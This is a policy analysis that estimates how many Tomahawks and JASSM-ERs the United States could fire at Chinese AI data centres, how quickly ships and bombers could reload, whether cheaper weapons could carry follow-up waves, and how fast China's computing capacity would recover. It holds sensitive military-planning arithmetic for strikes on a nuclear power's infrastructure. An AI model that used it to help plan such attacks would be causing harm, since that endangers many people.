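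Each comparison is flawed. At Shayrat, the Navy fired 59 missiles at many separate targets spread over an airfield, some of them in hardened shelters. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis said in a statement reported by Time that the strike destroyed or damaged 20 per cent of Syria's operational aircraft and left Syria unable to refuel or rearm aircraft at the base. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Syrian jets were soon flying again and attacking rebel-held areas, so the strike did not stop the activity that the United States wanted to punish.

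Barzeh is the closest comparison to a data centre, because the missiles were aimed at ordinary buildings that held valuable equipment. Lieutenant General Kenneth McKenzie told reporters that the site had had three buildings and a parking deck, "and now they don't". That is 19 missiles for each structure, which seems far more than an attacker short of missiles would use. The total probably overstates what destruction alone required, because the United States also wanted to limit the release of chemical agents it believed were at the site and to send Syria a strong message.

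The figure of seven missiles for the bunker may instead be too low. McKenzie said that Barzeh had been destroyed, but only that the bunker had been "successfully hit", and the briefing gives no way to tell how much damage the missiles did inside. In the transcript published as Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, General Dan Caine said the Tomahawks at Isfahan were aimed at "key surface infrastructure targets". He didn't say how many targets there were, so nobody outside the military can calculate the number of missiles per building from the total.

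A data centre campus could need more missiles than any of these sites or fewer than most of them, depending on its size and the attacker's aim. At Barzeh's rate of 19 missiles per structure, a campus of eight buildings would take about 150. Temporarily interrupting a site's work, as Iranian drones did to commercial data centres in the Gulf, should take far less than destroying the chips inside it. Destruction, in the sense used here, requires something closer to destroying the chips.

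The formula also doesn't show that *h* and *T* are related. A country that moves its chips from one large campus to ten small sites multiplies *T* by ten, but each small site has fewer buildings and should need fewer hits. The total would therefore rise much less than tenfold, though it would still rise because every site needs at least a few missiles. The attacker would also have to find all ten sites. Because *h* depends on the size of the site, taking *h* from the largest campuses and *T* from a list of mostly small sites would overestimate the total.

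### How many missiles get through

A missile counts towards *q* only if it launches and flies properly, gets past the defences, and then hits the right place and explodes. The success rates at these three stages multiply, so *q* depends on the defender as well as the weapon. In an invented example, if 95 per cent of missiles fly properly, 90 per cent of those get past the defences, and 95 per cent of those that get through hit and explode, *q* is about 0.81. If the defences let only 60 per cent through, *q* falls to about 0.54.

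The public record of the 2018 strike looks excellent for the attacker. McKenzie said he was confident that all 105 missiles had reached their targets. He also said that, as far as the United States could then tell, no Syrian weapon had any effect. Russia claimed that Syria had shot down a significant number of the missiles. According to the U.S. Air Force, Pentagon spokeswoman Dana White called this false and said Syria had launched nearly all of its defensive missiles after the last American missile had hit.

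The American account is more convincing than the Russian one because photographs showed the destruction at Barzeh. The photographs show that enough missiles arrived to cause that destruction, but not whether the number was 76 or 60, and both governments had a stake in that number.

Even if the American account is entirely right, it is weak evidence about China. Syria launched more than 40 defensive missiles, many of them probably without guidance, and most of them too late. The Pentagon saw no sign that Russia had used its air defences in Syria. The attackers also had advantages that the formula leaves out. Their missiles came from several directions, and fighters and electronic warfare aircraft supported the strike.

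The other two cases add little. The United States warned Russian forces before the Shayrat strike, and the Pentagon did not say in its statement how many of the 59 Tomahawks hit their targets. The June 2025 operation apparently did not test any defences. According to the account held by Airwars, Caine said the United States was unaware of any shots fired at its aircraft on the way in.

So none of these strikes faced a capable air defence that was alert and firing. China's defences are strong, and many of its AI facilities are far inland, which would give it more time to detect and engage a cruise missile. A value of *q* near 1 would be hard to justify, but it's hard to say whether 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3 is right, and the people who know most work with classified tests and models.

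Treating *q* as a fixed number is also a simplification. A site's defences can engage only so many missiles in a short time, so a larger salvo might lose a smaller share. Suppose, for illustration, that each site's defences can stop 10 missiles and that all the rest hit their target. An attacker would then need to launch 20 missiles to get 10 hits (*q* = 0.5), but only 50 to get 40 hits (*q* = 0.8). The formula allows any combination of *h* and *q*, but in practice a high *h* might come with a higher *q*.

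### Low and high cases

Two worked cases illustrate the range. Both assume 30 unnamed sites, a figure that is not a count of China's AI facilities.

- **Low case:** 10 hits per site and *q* = 0.8. This gives 30 × 10 / 0.8 = 375 missiles.
- **High case:** 40 hits per site and *q* = 0.5. This gives 30 × 40 / 0.5 = 2,400 missiles.

The high case is 6.4 times the low one. Changing one input at a time shows where the difference comes from:

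| Hits per site | *q* = 0.8 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 375 | 600 |
| 40 | 1,500 | 2,400 |

Raising *h* from 10 to 40 multiplies the total by four, while lowering *q* from 0.8 to 0.5 multiplies it by only 1.6. Most of the gap therefore comes from uncertainty about how many hits a site needs. *T* adds nothing to the gap because both cases assume 30 sites. With 60 sites, which is plausible given how limited the public data on China are, the totals would be 750 and 4,800.

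Both cases are close to what the United States has done before. The low case launches 12 or 13 missiles at each site, which is between the totals for the bunker and the storage site at Him Shinshar. The high case launches 80, slightly more than the 76 fired at Barzeh. A simpler estimate leaves out *h* and *q* and uses the average from the five past strikes, about 38 launches per site, which gives about 1,100 missiles for thirty sites. This is a useful middle figure, but it assumes defences as weak as those of Syria and Iran.

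The high case is probably pessimistic about any single site of ordinary size, because it assumes that 40 missiles fail or are stopped by defences at each of the 30 sites, 1,200 in all. But the number needed could be higher. If *q* were 0.3 against China, 40 hits at each of the 30 sites would take 4,000 missiles in total, and a list dominated by very large campuses could need more than 40 hits per site.

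The best estimate is that about 3,300 Tomahawks and JASSM-ERs remain in stock. The low case would use about a ninth of them and the high case nearly three-quarters, assuming none are set aside for other wars. The high case would also use more missiles than the roughly 2,100 of these two types that American forces fired at Iran in 39 days.

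## How many missiles can be launched at once, and how soon again

The number of ships, submarines and aircraft within range limits the size of a wave, whatever the size of the stockpile, because missiles in depots or on ships out of range can't be used. Of the two main missiles, this limit affects the Tomahawk more than the JASSM-ER. The Navy owns more Tomahawks than it could plausibly bring within range of China and fire at once, while the Air Force's working bombers could probably carry all the remaining JASSM-ERs in one flight.

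### Launch cells

American destroyers and cruisers carry their Tomahawks in vertical launch cells, upright compartments below the deck that each store and fire one Tomahawk. The same cells hold the missiles that protect the ship from aircraft and other missiles, so each Tomahawk leaves less room for those.

The Navy classifies the exact mix of missiles on each ship. CSIS estimates that Tomahawks typically fill 10 to 50 per cent of a ship's launch cells, or 10 to 61 missiles. The upper figure is half of a cruiser's 122 cells, but the *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, counts only seven cruisers and 74 destroyers. A destroyer has up to 96 cells, so 10 to 48 Tomahawks is a better range for most of the fleet.

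At 30 Tomahawks each, 74 destroyers would carry 2,220, slightly more than the estimated 2,100 left, but the Navy can't put all 74 in one place. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Maintenance Delays for Conventional Navy Ships* (2025), a destroyer of the main class will spend an average of nine years, over a quarter of its planned life, out of the fleet for maintenance. That leaves about 55 available at a time, some of them training or assigned to other regions. In a model of a war over Taiwan, the Heritage Foundation's *Integrated Deployment Ratio and Timing for U.S. Aircraft and Ships* treats 33 per cent of American forces as forward-based. At 30 Tomahawks each, a third of the 74 destroyers could fire about 750.

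The Navy could add more launchers, but not quickly. The Congressional Budget Office's *Increasing the Size and Missile Capability of the Navy's Fleet* (2026) examines three ways to add them by 2030: fitting them to existing and reactivated warships, to used merchant ships, or to used unmanned vessels.

### The submarines that carry the most

The largest single loads are on four Ohio-class submarines, which the Navy converted from nuclear missions to carry up to 154 Tomahawks each. TWZ's *Prized Ohio Class Guided Missile Submarine USS Georgia Heading Into Retirement* (2026) says they typically carry only about 100. The Navy is retiring all four:

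| Fiscal year | Submarine retiring | Maximum Tomahawks on those that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Georgia | 462 |
| 2027 | Ohio | 308 |
| 2028 | Florida | 154 |
| 2029 | Michigan | 0 |

This schedule has already slipped. Fabey, in *SSGNs spared fiscal year 2026 decommissionings*, reported that the Navy had earlier planned to retire Ohio and Florida in fiscal 2026. The schedule could slip again, but a submarine still in service is not always ready to sail. Seapower's *USS Michigan Successfully Undocks at Puget Sound Naval Shipyard* (2026) reported that Michigan left dry dock on 18 November 2026 and still had work to finish at the pier. In early December, then, at most two of the four were available.

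Nineteen enlarged Virginia-class submarines, each with room for up to 40 Tomahawks, are to replace the four Ohios. Together they would hold up to 760 missiles, compared with 616 on the Ohios. The first is due in fiscal 2029 and the last in fiscal 2038, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy to Reclassify Virginia Payload Module-equipped SSNs to SSGNs* (2026). Lendon (2026) writes in *The US Navy's plan for almost 20 guided-missile subs* that each Ohio has two alternating crews, so it can spend about twice as long on patrol as a Virginia with one. The Navy also has 47 ordinary attack submarines, most with 12 launch cells.

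### Why a ship has to go back to port

A destroyer that has fired its Tomahawks can't take on more at sea. Eckstein (2023) explains in *US Navy prioritizes 'game-changing' rearming capability for ships* that a crane has to slowly lower each missile canister, with explosives inside, upright into its cell. At sea, waves move both the crane and the ship. Even beside a pier, one cell can take half an hour to load, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Holds First TRAM At-Sea VLS Loading Test*. At that pace, thirty Tomahawks would take about 15 hours, and all 96 cells would take two days of continuous work.

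The voyage usually takes longer than the loading. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* (2026) allows up to two weeks to reach a suitable port in Guam, Japan, Hawaii or the continental United States, then two to five days to reload. A ship two weeks from port would be gone for about a month. During the fighting in the Red Sea, warships left their stations for up to two weeks to rearm, according to TWZ's *Navy's Unwanted Sea Base Ship Will Test At-Sea Rearming Of Warships*. Two to five weeks is a reasonable interval between full salvos from the same ship, provided that the port has Tomahawks waiting. If it doesn't, the wait could grow by another 14 to 21 days, Heritage's figure for shipping supplies across the Pacific.

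The Navy has been trying to shorten the interval by reloading at sea. In its best-known trial, on 11 October 2024, sailors on the cruiser Chosin used a hydraulic device to load a canister while the ship was under way off San Diego. The Navy Secretary called the test "a complete success" and said that the accompanying transfers between ships had worked in Sea State 4, which means moderate waves. But the canister was empty, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Demonstrates First At-Sea Reloading of Vertical Launching System* (2024), so the trial fell far short of loading dozens of live missiles.

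In 2025 the Navy reloaded the destroyer Farragut from a crane ship. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Tests At-Sea VLS Reloading During Command Drills* describes two methods, an ordinary crane at the front of the ship and a new frame-style loader at the back. A crane ship could be useful because it allows rearming at a sheltered anchorage. But the Farragut was moored during the test, so a destroyer would still have to leave its firing position to reload.

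The Navy had hoped to field the hydraulic device by 2026 or 2027. TWZ's coverage of the fiscal 2027 budget request found that the Navy still had no real capacity to rearm surface warships at sea, and that part of a $177.7 million request would pay for another demonstration. Members of the House Armed Services Committee have asked for a briefing on the plans, according to Naval News' *U.S. Congress Wants to Review At-Sea VLS Reloading Plans*. The Navy has slightly more capacity to rearm submarines, because two support ships can load missiles onto them at sea.

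### What happened in the Iran war

CSIS judged that the Navy may have fired nearly all the Tomahawks it had in the region, assuming two guided missile submarines were there. With full loads, those submarines could have fired 308 of the 1,000 or more Tomahawks used. Firing the other 700 or so would have emptied the Tomahawk cells of about 23 ships carrying 30 each.

The daily rate of fire fell, with more than 850 missiles launched in the first month and perhaps 150 in the remaining nine days. Empty launch cells may have been one reason, along with the switch to cheap bombs.

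One carrier group's record suggests that some ships did reload. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth credited the Abraham Lincoln's strike group with launching 450 Tomahawks (Barrett, 2026, *USS Abraham Lincoln to shift home port to Naval Base Kitsap-Bremerton*). The carrier cannot launch Tomahawks, so its escorts must have fired them. Even five destroyers with Tomahawks in half their cells would start with only 240. Either the escorts returned to port for more, or the 450 includes missiles from ships that joined the group for part of its deployment.

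### Bombers

The Air Force has roughly 150 long-range bombers of three types, according to Trench Art's *The U.S. Air Force Has Too Few Missiles* (2026). The usual published loads are 24 JASSMs for a B-1B, 20 for a B-52 and 16 for a B-2. Bloomberg compared 425 missiles to one mission by 17 B-1Bs, which is consistent with the published B-1B load.

At an average of 20 missiles per bomber, the whole fleet could carry about 3,000. The Air Force's published readiness rates for bombers have been around half in recent years, but 75 bombers could still carry 1,500 missiles, more than the roughly 800 to 1,200 JASSM-ERs that remain. Some of the B-52s and B-2s also have a nuclear role, and a president about to attack China would probably want to hold those back, but even 50 bombers could carry 1,000. Fighters can launch the missile too, though they carry fewer and need bases closer to the target.

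How often a bomber can repeat the trip is harder to establish. American aircraft fired about 1,000 JASSM-ERs in the first four weeks against Iran, or 36 a day, which is one and a half B-1B loads. The bombers soon had cheaper weapons to drop, so distance is a better guide to the maximum than this rate. The B-2s that bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 flew for about 37 hours on the round trip from Missouri. Allowing time for inspection, loading and rest, one strike every three days seems a fair assumption for a bomber based in the United States. A nearer base might allow one a day.

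Nearer bases require an ally's consent or are exposed to Chinese missiles. In the Iran war, B-52s carrying JASSMs flew from Royal Air Force bases, which required British consent. Japan or Australia would have to agree to the use of its bases for an attack on China itself, and might refuse. Guam is American territory and has the Air Force's largest munitions store. But Heritage notes that it is within range of hundreds of Chinese ballistic missiles, and that strikes could close key airfields for 2 to 12 days. Bombers that fly from the United States instead must refuel in the air several times, and their tankers also need runways. The bases would be intact at the start of a surprise first salvo, but a second would probably have to come after China had retaliated.

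### A worked example

Suppose that the United States assembles the following force. The numbers are notional, but the load on each launcher is within the ranges above.

| Launcher | Number | Missiles on each | First salvo | Time until the next load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyers | 12 | 30 Tomahawks | 360 | 2–5 weeks |
| Ohio-class submarines | 2 | 100 Tomahawks | 200 | 2–5 weeks |
| Attack submarines | 10 | 12 Tomahawks | 120 | 2–5 weeks |
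| B-52 bombers | 20 | 20 JASSM-ERs | 400 | 3 days |
| B-1B bombers | 10 | 24 JASSM-ERs | 240 | 3 days |
| **Total** | | | **1,320** | |

This total is only moderately sensitive to the uncertainty about destroyer loads. It falls to 1,080 if each destroyer carries 10 Tomahawks and rises to 1,536 if each carries 48.

A first salvo of 1,320 missiles is three and a half times the low case of 375 and more than the middle figure of 1,100, but only 55 per cent of the high case of 2,400. The bombers could return after three days, but only 160 to 560 JASSM-ERs would be left, which would raise the total launched to between 1,480 and 1,880. Once the ships and submarines came back with another 680 Tomahawks, the total would reach between 2,160 and 2,560. The high case would therefore take at least two to five weeks, and if the lower stock estimate is right, the ships would have to make a second trip to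 port.

That interval is a serious weakness in a first wave, because China could move chips out of undamaged buildings between salvos. It matters much less for follow-up waves, because an attacker need not return until there is something new to hit, and a large data centre takes much longer than a few weeks to build.

The example also assumes that every launcher survives. In Heritage's simulation of a long war with China, missile shortages seem to ease in the later stages only because the ships and aircraft that would have fired the missiles are gone, which Heritage calls the "Launcher Paradox." An attacker that loses a third of its ships after the first salvo needs fewer Tomahawks for the second but also does less damage.

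### Massing before the strike

An attacker who chooses the date can wait for ships to finish maintenance, fill more of their cells with Tomahawks and gather submarines from other oceans. If the force in the example had 24 destroyers with 48 Tomahawks each, two Ohio-class submarines with full loads of 154, and 20 attack submarines, it could fire 1,700 Tomahawks. With the same 30 bombers, the first salvo would be 2,340 missiles, and three more B-52s would bring it up to the high case. Launcher numbers alone therefore don't rule out a very large first wave if the attacker has time to prepare.

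The salvo would use about four-fifths of the remaining Tomahawks. Raising a destroyer's load from 30 Tomahawks to 48 takes 18 cells from other weapons, mostly those that defend the ship, and those cells stay empty after launch. The ships would then have to sail to port with fewer defensive missiles than usual, just when China had the most reason to attack them.

China might also see the force gathering, because commercial satellites can photograph destroyers leaving port and bombers and tankers crowding onto airfields. Submarines are the hardest to detect, and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute told Lendon that they can wait close to China "in relative safety", but they would supply under a quarter of the missiles in the larger salvo. With a few weeks' warning, China could alert its air defences, move some of its chips or strike the bases first.

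The Navy also cannot keep such a force in place indefinitely while it waits for evidence that a rival is close to AGI. The Abraham Lincoln spent 322 days at sea on a six-month deployment that was extended twice, and Barrett reports that sailors' families complained of food shortages and raised concerns about self-harm. The carrier is now due for a long maintenance period. A government that massed its ships too early might have to send many of them home before the strike.

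## Whether follow-up waves could use cheaper weapons

The totals so far assume that every strike on an AI facility uses a Tomahawk or a JASSM-ER. Someone who thinks a long campaign is feasible can reply that only the first wave needs these missiles. Once the attacker has disabled the air defences, its aircraft can fly close to rebuilt sites and drop guided bombs, which the United States has in abundance. Follow-up waves would then use few of the scarce missiles, so the campaign would depend little on how fast factories replace them.

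### The shift to bombs over Iran

The Iran war is the best evidence that follow-up waves could use cheaper weapons. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 39 days. During the campaign they shifted from long-range missiles to short-range weapons, which CSIS links to the destruction of Iran's air defences. In March, as the shift was beginning, CNAS (2026) estimated that the United States had hundreds of thousands of direct-attack munitions (weapons that an aircraft releases fairly close to the target). CNAS expected this stock to support attacks on Iran for an extended period, provided that the United States kept air superiority.

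According to published counts, the Navy and Air Force together fired about 60 Tomahawks and JASSM-ERs a day in the first month and 25 a day in roughly the last ten days. As a rough estimate, if American forces struck 330 targets every day and used at most one of these missiles per target, the share of targets struck with them fell from almost a fifth to about 8 per cent.

A similar shift over China would make a suppression campaign much easier to sustain. The hypothetical country in the first section used 500 missiles a year in follow-up waves and received 300, so it eventually ran out. If bombs replaced all but 8 per cent of those missiles, it would need only 40 missiles a year and could continue indefinitely.

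But even after a month of bombing, American forces apparently still needed standoff missiles for the most distant or best defended targets in Iran, and many AI facilities in China would fit that description.

### What the cheaper weapons can do

| Weapon | Approximate unit cost | Range | Warhead or bomb size | Stock in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb with a JDAM guidance kit | Under $100,000, including $66,000 for the kit | 17 miles, or 50 with wings | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 pounds | Very large |
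| Small Diameter Bomb I and II | $67,000 and $265,000 | More than 40 miles | 200–250 pounds | Large |
| LUCAS drone | $35,000 | 500 miles | 40 pounds | Unknown, but small in the spring |
| Low-cost cruise missiles | $355,000 | Varies by design | Varies by design | Mostly test missiles |
| JASSM-ER, for comparison | $2.6 million | More than 575 miles | 1,000 pounds | 800–1,200 |

*China's Challenge to America in East Asia*, by Vernon, gives the JDAM ranges used here and reports that the United States has bought over 400,000 of the kits in 25 years. US forces have dropped many of them since. Vernon's price of under $20,000 is much lower than the CSIS figure used here, which comes from recent budget documents.

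LUCAS, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is an American copy of Iran's Shahed-136 drone. It is the only cheap long-range weapon in the table that American forces used against Iran, though they did not have enough for salvos as large as Iran's. Twenty-five of the drones carry as much warhead weight as one JASSM-ER and cost $875,000, about a third of the missile's price. That saving disappears if each drone is less than a third as likely as the missile to get through, which is quite possible against alert defences because propeller-driven drones are slow.

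Warhead weight is also a crude measure, since 25 small explosions may damage a solid building less than a single large one. Small warheads can still interrupt a site's work temporarily, as Iranian drones did in the Gulf. LUCAS therefore looks more useful for repeatedly disrupting sites than for destroying them.

### Low-cost cruise missiles: mostly plans

The cheaper weapons that could matter most are new cruise missiles that fly much farther than a guided bomb and cost a fraction of a Tomahawk's price. On 13 May 2026, the Pentagon announced framework agreements for them with Anduril, CoAspire, Leidos and Zone 5. According to TWZ's *10,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Three Years Procurement Plan Laid Out* (2026), the aim is to buy more than 10,000 over three years, starting in 2027.

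A framework agreement sets terms for later contracts and is not itself an order. Reuters' *Pentagon strikes agreements with defense firms on containerized missiles* (2026) says only that the Pentagon could "potentially" acquire that many. These missiles are also surface-launched, at least at first, so the United States would have to fire them from ships or friendly territory within range.

In July the Pentagon reached further agreements with Anduril, CoAspire and Zone 5 for air-launched versions. TWZ's *USAF Plans To Buy 28,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Five Years* reports that the seven-year contracts will follow only if the missiles pass their tests and Congress provides the money. For fiscal 2027 the Air Force requested $355 million for the first 1,000, which gives the unit cost in the table. Of that, $300 million depends on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that Congress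 might not pass.

By the autumn the companies had made uneven progress:

- **Anduril** had flown a version of its Barracuda-500M that drops from cargo aircraft dozens of times since September 2024. In July it had yet to fly the version that hangs under a wing. ExecutiveGov's *AFRL Verifies Anduril Barracuda-M WOSA Compliance* describes an Air Force check of the missile's software around the start of October, but this tested whether the design was modular, not whether the missile could get past air defences. Anduril aims to begin air-launched deliveries in 2027.
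- **Leidos** expects a first Army order for 3,000 missiles. In October, the booster that will push each missile out of its container still had to go through qualification, according to Defense Daily's *X-Bow To Supply Rocket Booster For Leidos Low-Cost Cruise Missile*. The supplier expects full-rate production in 2027.
- **Zone 5** has delivered some of its Rusty Dagger missiles to Ukraine, though TWZ could not establish whether Ukraine was using them in combat.
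- **CoAspire** has shown film of long-range test flights from the summer of 2025.

A fifth company, Castelion, makes a faster missile called Blackbeard for about half a million dollars. The Vanguard USA's *Blackbeard hypersonic missile shown leaving truck launcher* reports that the Navy bought 50 early missiles in June and that a September order covers 444 more. On 18 September a Navy fighter carried two test missiles but did not release them. Castelion has not disclosed the range, so outsiders can't tell whether Blackbeard could reach sites far inland.

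The main production runs start in 2027, so at the end of 2026 American forces will probably have few of the cheaper weapons beyond test missiles and perhaps some early Blackbeards. After that, the two cruise missile programmes could in theory supply almost 9,000 missiles a year, compared with the several hundred Tomahawks and JASSMs due in 2026.

This comparison overstates the new missiles' advantage, because some have much smaller warheads. Anduril has advertised a payload of a little over 100 pounds for the Barracuda-500. If all 28,000 air-launched missiles carried 100 pounds, their combined warhead weight would equal that of 2,800 JASSMs, or 560 a year over five years. The ten missiles needed to match one JASSM's warhead weight would cost about $3.5 million, more than one JASSM costs. Other designs may carry more, but the main appeal of these missiles may be that several new factories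 can make them quickly.

Many analysts want the United States to go further in this direction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that the country should reform its defence industry around "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. TWZ stresses that the new missiles would complement the expensive ones rather than replace them.

### Whether China's air defences would stay broken

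Guided bombs are available now, so the argument for cheap follow-up waves depends mostly on whether the United States could reduce China's air defences as it did Iran's, and the evidence is discouraging. In a CSIS war game over Taiwan, American players fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks, about 4,000 of them JASSMs. Defense Daily quotes Seth Jones of CSIS as writing that Chinese defences would probably keep most aircraft from getting close enough to drop short-range munitions, especially early in a conflict. According to J News Network's summary, the November CSIS update warned that China's defences would take much longer to reduce than Iran's and that air superiority might not be achievable.

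The time between waves is an even bigger problem for the argument. The shift to bombs over Iran took place within one continuous 39-day campaign. Follow-up waves against AI facilities would come months or years apart, each after China had rebuilt something worth striking. China could use each interval to repair its radars, build more missile launchers and put them around the new sites.

The attacker would then have two choices. It could break the defences again at the start of each wave, which would take more standoff missiles and cancel much of the saving. Or it could keep aircraft over China between waves to stop the defences from recovering. That would be an open-ended air war against a nuclear power, a far larger undertaking than striking data centres, and it would also use up missiles.

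Iran also shows that a defender can keep many of its missiles through heavy bombing. Homeland Security News Wire's *America Cannot Destroy Iran's Missiles. China's Will Be a Far Greater Challenge* cites a Wall Street Journal report that, according to American intelligence, Iran still has 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles after months of American and Israeli operations. Missiles are much easier to hide than large data centres, so this is weak evidence about whether AI facilities would survive. It is better evidence that a defender could keep fighting, which matters because China's surviving missiles could hit the bases that American bombers and fighters fly from.

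### The range problem

The November update divides most conventional munitions into nine categories. According to Interfax, seven fared poorly, and only bombs, air-to-air missiles and other short-range munitions had no significant limits in most scenarios. CSIS notes that the United States has plenty of weapons as powerful and accurate as its long-range missiles, but with ranges under 300 miles. Fletcher calls having to fall back on these shorter-range weapons a range problem.

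A shorter-range weapon has to be launched closer to its target. For a hypothetical site 500 miles from the coast, an aircraft could launch a JASSM-ER, which has a published range of at least 575 miles, from 75 miles out at sea. An aircraft with a 300-mile weapon would have to fly 200 miles inland and back, and one with a winged JDAM bomb about 450 miles each way. The bomb is cheap, but the cost of each strike also includes the aircraft and crews the attacker expects to lose.

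An attacker that wants to strike often also needs closer bases. The Air Force flew an average of 250 sorties a day over Iran, according to RealClearDefense's *Closing the Missile (Defense) Gap* (2026). Seventy-five working bombers based in the United States, each making a trip every three days, would fly only 25 a day. Bombers carry more than fighters, and not all of the 250 sorties dropped weapons, but a campaign near that pace would still need bases in the western Pacific. Iranian attacks damaged more than a dozen Air Force aircraft on the ground, and China could fire many more missiles at such bases.

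Protecting the bases requires interceptors (missiles that shoot down other missiles), which are even scarcer than Tomahawks. The November update estimates that the United States has used two-thirds of its prewar Patriot interceptors and about half of those for THAAD, a longer-range system. The Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* argues that the United States probably could not sustain offensive operations against China without enough interceptors. Using bombs instead of standoff missiles would therefore ease the shortage of standoff missiles but worsen the shortage of interceptors, which CSIS considers more serious.

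### Stealth bombers as a partial exception

The B-2 stealth bomber is designed to fly through defences that would stop other aircraft. It can take off from the United States, so it depends less on exposed bases, though not less on tankers. In principle, it could therefore drop cheap bombs on a defended site without general air superiority.

The Air Force has only 19 B-2s, each of which can carry 16 bombs of 2,000 pounds. If half the fleet were ready to fly, it could carry about 150 bombs, enough for ten at each of 15 sites. Even a small fleet could therefore deliver a substantial follow-up wave if its aircraft reached their targets.

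The United States cannot replace a lost B-2, because production ended long ago. If each aircraft has a 95 per cent chance of returning from a mission, it has only a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten missions. A force of ten would therefore be down to about six, even if the president held none back for their nuclear role.

All the B-2s that bombed Iran in June 2025 returned, but they met no known fire on the way in and flew as part of a force of more than 125 aircraft. The raid is therefore weak evidence about losses over China. The Air Force plans to buy at least 100 B-21s, the successor to the B-2, which would make occasional losses easier to bear in the 2030s. For now, stealth bombers could plausibly support a few follow-up waves against a small number of sites, but not an indefinite campaign.

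### When cheaper weapons would be enough

Cheaper weapons could make follow-up waves affordable in two main ways. In the first, the United States would win air superiority over the sites and either keep it or regain it cheaply before each wave. It would also need enough bombs, and bases that are close enough to support the bombing and can survive Chinese attacks. Only the supply of bombs is clearly in place today. The United States does not have air superiority over China, and the war with Iran has used up many of the interceptors that would protect the bases.

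The second option is to use low-cost cruise missiles, which don't require air superiority. The United States would need thousands of them, with enough range to reach inland sites and warheads large enough to do lasting damage, and a reasonable share would have to get through. It doesn't have thousands today but might by 2028 or 2029, if the tests go well and Congress pays for them. Nothing published shows how the missiles would fare against Chinese defences, which will also have improved by then. A campaign that began in late 2026 would therefore have to rely mainly on Tomahawks and JASSM-ERs for its follow-up waves as well as its first wave.

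## How fast destroyed computing capacity comes back

A campaign's use of missiles after the first wave depends on how quickly China recovers. It could recover in three ways:

- **New sites:** China repairs damaged data centres or builds new ones, and fills them with chips.
- **Reassigned chips:** the government takes surviving chips from other users and gives them to the leading AI project.
- **Better algorithms:** researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computation, so the remaining chips achieve more.

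Only new and repaired sites give the attacker new targets. Reassigned chips may already be running in buildings that the first wave did not hit, and a better algorithm is not a physical target. The programme could therefore recover even if the attacker destroyed every new or repaired site.

### A model of the delay

A quantitative model published in 2026 combines all three. It works in four steps:

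1. It sets a target, which is the computation needed to train a system that the attacker wants to prevent, such as superintelligence. The target is in effective computation, meaning physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. It forecasts how much computing capacity the United States and China will have, using a forecast of global growth and public data on each country's share.
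3. It forecasts algorithmic progress with a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. More computing capacity leads to faster progress, because researchers can run more experiments and more AI assistants.
4. It removes the destroyed capacity from the forecast and measures how much later the defender reaches the target.

The author varied the share of capacity destroyed, whether the attacker also hit the chip supply chain, whether the strikes continued, and whether the defender gave its surviving chips to one company.

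| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, once | 50–90 per cent of existing capacity | Very little lasting delay |
| Chip supply, once | Factories that make and package advanced chips | Longest delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the strike comes early |
| Combined, once | Data centres and chip supply | Longest delay not much greater, but later strikes still work |
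| Persistent | 90 per cent of capacity at once, then 90 per cent of each month's additions | Much longer delay |

In the persistent scenario, the attacker also destroys chip factories, so the defender makes few new chips and loses most of those soon after installing them.

The author estimates that attacks on computing capacity would delay a rival by roughly one to five years overall. But in the scenarios where the strike came in the last year before superintelligence, none delayed the rival by more than three years. The two results are consistent if longer delays require an earlier strike, before most of the chips the programme will need have been made. A single strike on data centres alone would probably cause a delay of about a year or less.

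The model gives results by the share of capacity destroyed, regardless of how many sites or missiles that takes, and assumes the strikes succeed. It can therefore help estimate what a campaign would gain, but not whether the United States could carry it out.

### Why a single strike fades

A simple example shows why destroying even 90 per cent of existing capacity has so little effect. It assumes that China has 100 units of capacity, that this would double every year without a strike, and that construction continues as planned after a strike. It also assumes that the strike does not damage chip factories, and it ignores improvements in algorithms.

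| Years after the strike | No strike | 90 per cent destroyed once | 90 per cent destroyed, then 90 per cent of all additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 40 |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 80 |

After a single strike, China's computing capacity passes its previous level within a year. By the third year it is only about two months behind schedule, because the 90 units lost are few compared with the 700 added since.

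In the persistent case, China always has a tenth of the capacity it would otherwise have had, which puts it about 3.3 years behind. Its capacity still doubles every year, so in the terms used earlier this is a long delay rather than denial. To keep China's capacity below a fixed level permanently, the attacker would eventually have to destroy almost all the capacity China adds.

### What reassignment can do

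In the model, the defending government can also respond by centralising. It gives nine-tenths of the surviving chips, and of all later additions, to the leading company, which then stops serving customers and uses all its chips for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined strike. After some of the smaller strikes, the leading company ends up with more capacity than it would have had without an attack.

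A strike could leave the leading company with more computing capacity for research than it had before. Suppose the company controls 20 of a country's 100 units and uses 37 per cent of them for customers, the share assumed in the model. That leaves 12.6 units for research. A strike then destroys 80 per cent of the country's capacity, including most of the company's own. If the company receives nine-tenths of the remaining 20 units and uses them all for research, it has 18, over 40 per cent more than it had for research before the strike.

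Reassignment is also the fastest form of recovery. A government could order it within days, although moving chips or reorganising the work would take longer.

China would probably gain less from reassigning chips after a strike than the model suggests, partly because it may centralise them beforehand. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that Beijing will pool its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one Chinese company can nearly match American laboratories. If it has done this before a strike, few chips will be left to reassign, and the large clusters will be the obvious targets.

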